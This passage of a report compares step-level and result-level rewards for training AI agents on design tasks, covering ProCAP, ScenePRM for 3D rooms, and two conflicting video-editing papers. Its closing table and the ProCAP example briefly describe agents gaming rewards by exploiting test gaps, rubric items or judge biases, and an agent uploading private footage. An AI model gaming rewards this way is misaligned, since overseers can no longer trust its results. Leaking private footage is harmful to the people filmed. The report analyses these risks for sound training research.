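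*ProCAP* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) adds credit for individual steps to the credit for the result, so a good step in a failed run can offset some of the blame. An AI judge labels each step separately for progress, use of known information, and compliance with the task. In one example, an agent has to remove a song from every playlist. It removes the song from one playlist but forgets another that it has already seen. It gets +0.5 for the progress and −0.6 for forgetting the other playlist, for a total of −0.1.

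Compliance instead sets a ceiling, so a step that breaks a core requirement can't score above −0.9 before averaging, however much progress it makes. For the club fair, an agent that uploaded students' footage to an outside service couldn't make up for it by producing cleaner sound. ProCAP beat GRPO by 4.1 points with a 4-billion-parameter model and 9.9 points with a 9-billion-parameter one, averaged over three sets of computer tasks.

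### Scoring a half-furnished room

ALFWorld and similar tests check whether an agent finished its task. Building 3D rooms is closer to design, and it has a practical advantage over making films because people can look at and measure a half-furnished room. In *FUNCROOM-AGENT*, Feng, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to work in five stages to build rooms for particular activities. It starts with the walls and main furniture, then adds things hung on walls or ceilings, objects on surfaces, and finally the small objects inside or on top of those.

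At each stage the agent makes eight versions from the same partial room. Software builds and renders each one. A version that fails to build gets −1. An AI judge scores the rest on realism, function, layout and fit with the request, and also considers whether the room can still be completed properly. The agent learns from how the versions compare, and the best one becomes the starting point for the next stage. Feng and colleagues call this reward ScenePRM.

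| Training | Required activity areas present | Required objects present | Objects that belong in the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating example rooms | 58.9% | 69.4% | 44.2% |
| Imitation, then reward for the finished room | 76.4% | 73.0% | 51.9% |
| Imitation, then ScenePRM | 82.5% | 86.3% | 65.7% |

This is the best evidence here for rewarding steps in design work, but the two rewards differ in more than timing. ScenePRM also compares several versions of each stage and continues from the best. The three measures count what is in the room, which suits a reward that checks for those things along the way. Fifteen people, including five interior designers, preferred the fully trained agent's rooms to those of five other systems, but they didn't rate rooms from the version trained on finished rooms. So the evidence that ScenePRM beats a reward for the finished room comes only from AI judges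 using checklists that people had corrected.

The method should suit faults that are visible as soon as they occur. One rival system placed a floor lamp in the line of sight in an eye-test room, and a judge could catch that before the system adds anything else. A film's pacing is harder to judge at the rough-cut stage, because music and narration can still change it.

### Why two papers on video editing disagree

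The GRPB and FACT papers both tested 9-billion-parameter agents on AgenticVBench, with conflicting results. In the GRPB paper, Yan and colleagues found that process reward did better than a reward based on the final ranking (13.7% vs. 12.0%). In the later FACT paper, Yan and colleagues found that process reward did worse than a terminal reward (9.7% vs. 12.3%).

| | GRPB paper | FACT paper |
|---|---|---|
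| Untrained model | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| Process reward | 13.7% | 9.7% |
| Terminal reward | – | 12.3% |
| Ranking reward at the end of the run | 12.0% | 9.8% |
| GRPB | 15.7% | 14.3% |

Part of the conflict comes from comparing different things. The FACT paper lists terminal reward and ranking reward separately, and its process reward performs almost the same as its ranking reward, which is the comparison the GRPB paper made. All the GRPB paper's trained versions kept the process reward, so it did not compare steps with results. Its 12.0% is the score for process reward plus a ranking at the end, and few runs received any credit from that ranking. Its "process" reward covers only automatic checks, such as whether the film exported, so it also has little in common with Lightman and colleagues' step labels.

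The papers also calculate their averages differently. FACT uses a simple mean of four task types, while GRPB gives some types more weight. With a simple mean, process reward scores 12.9% in the GRPB paper, still more than three points above FACT's 9.7%. So scores for the same kind of training differ more between the papers than scores for different rewards differ within either one.

Chance could explain differences of this size. If an agent has a 12% chance of passing each of 100 tasks, its score will vary by about 3.2 points (one standard deviation) from luck alone. Training adds more variation, and the FACT paper lists only one random seed (the starting point for the random choices made in training). On the paper's own set of 337 editing requests, terminal reward scored slightly higher for the 9-billion-parameter model (2.10 against 2.08 out of 5) and slightly lower for the 4-billion-parameter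 model (2.07 against 2.10).

People's preferences in the GRPB paper hint at yet another order. They chose GRPB's films over those from process reward 54.0% of the time and over those from the ranking reward 51.6% of the time, which suggests that the ranking reward did slightly better than process reward. But they never compared those two directly, and the gap could easily be chance.

These results don't show which reward is better for video editing. In both papers, GRPB, which combines process checks with a preference between finished films, scored higher on AgenticVBench than the simpler rewards in the table. This modestly supports using both, though the evidence comes from one group testing its own method. A stronger test would train agents several times each on process checks alone, final verdicts alone and both, then have people compare all the films.

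### When people answer for their methods or their results

Psychologists have studied a similar choice by telling people they will be held accountable for either their reasoning or their results. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996), in *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality*, found that people who expected to explain how they reached their judgements did better than people who weren't accountable to anyone. Accountability for results didn't help, and in some respects it made people's judgements worse.

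Later studies found limits to the benefits of process accountability. In *The Effects of Process and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Process and Performance*, De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) had people predict a value from several clues. Holding people accountable for their process helped when each clue added its own amount to the answer, but the advantage disappeared when the meaning of one clue depended on another. Design choices often depend on each other in this way. For example, an interview might drag only when it is set to slow music.

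When people have time and regular feedback, holding them accountable for results can work better than holding them accountable for their reasoning. In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand people to different kinds of accountability in a ten-month forecasting tournament. Those accountable for accuracy forecast better than those accountable for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. But people accountable for reasoning shared knowledge more effectively, which helped others forecast. People accountable for both forecast better than those accountable only for reasoning, and shared knowledge more effectively than those accountable only for accuracy.

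The people in these experiments knew in advance what they would have to answer for and could try harder, whereas training changes an agent after it has acted, so the results may not carry over. Forecasters also find out whether they were right, and a film editor never gets such definite feedback. The experiments are a better guide to managing the people who judge the films. Asking them to explain their choices may make them more careful, and it gives the trainer reasons as well as votes.

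### Matching the reward to the work

Nobody has compared all these rewards on the same design projects, so the table is a judgement based on mathematics, simulations, 3D rooms and a few small studies of video editing.

| Kind of work | What to reward | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Work that software can check fully, such as links, exports and text contrast | The result | The agent exploits whatever the tests leave out. |
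| Long tasks that the agent nearly always fails | The result, plus a single payment for each new piece of progress | The agent meets rubric items that don't help. |
| Work that people can open and use partway, such as a 3D room or a website | Each completed stage and the finished work | An unusual design loses points before it is complete. |
| Matters of taste, such as the pacing of a film | Comparisons between finished versions, with step rewards only for technical checks | The agent learns the judge's biases. |
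| Steps that affect how people will judge later work, such as writing a checklist | An overseer's approval, given before the results are in | The agent misses good plans that the overseer didn't foresee. |
| Steps that could break a firm rule, such as handling private footage | The result, with a penalty for breaking the rule that no amount of progress can offset | A rule that is too broad blocks harmless work. |
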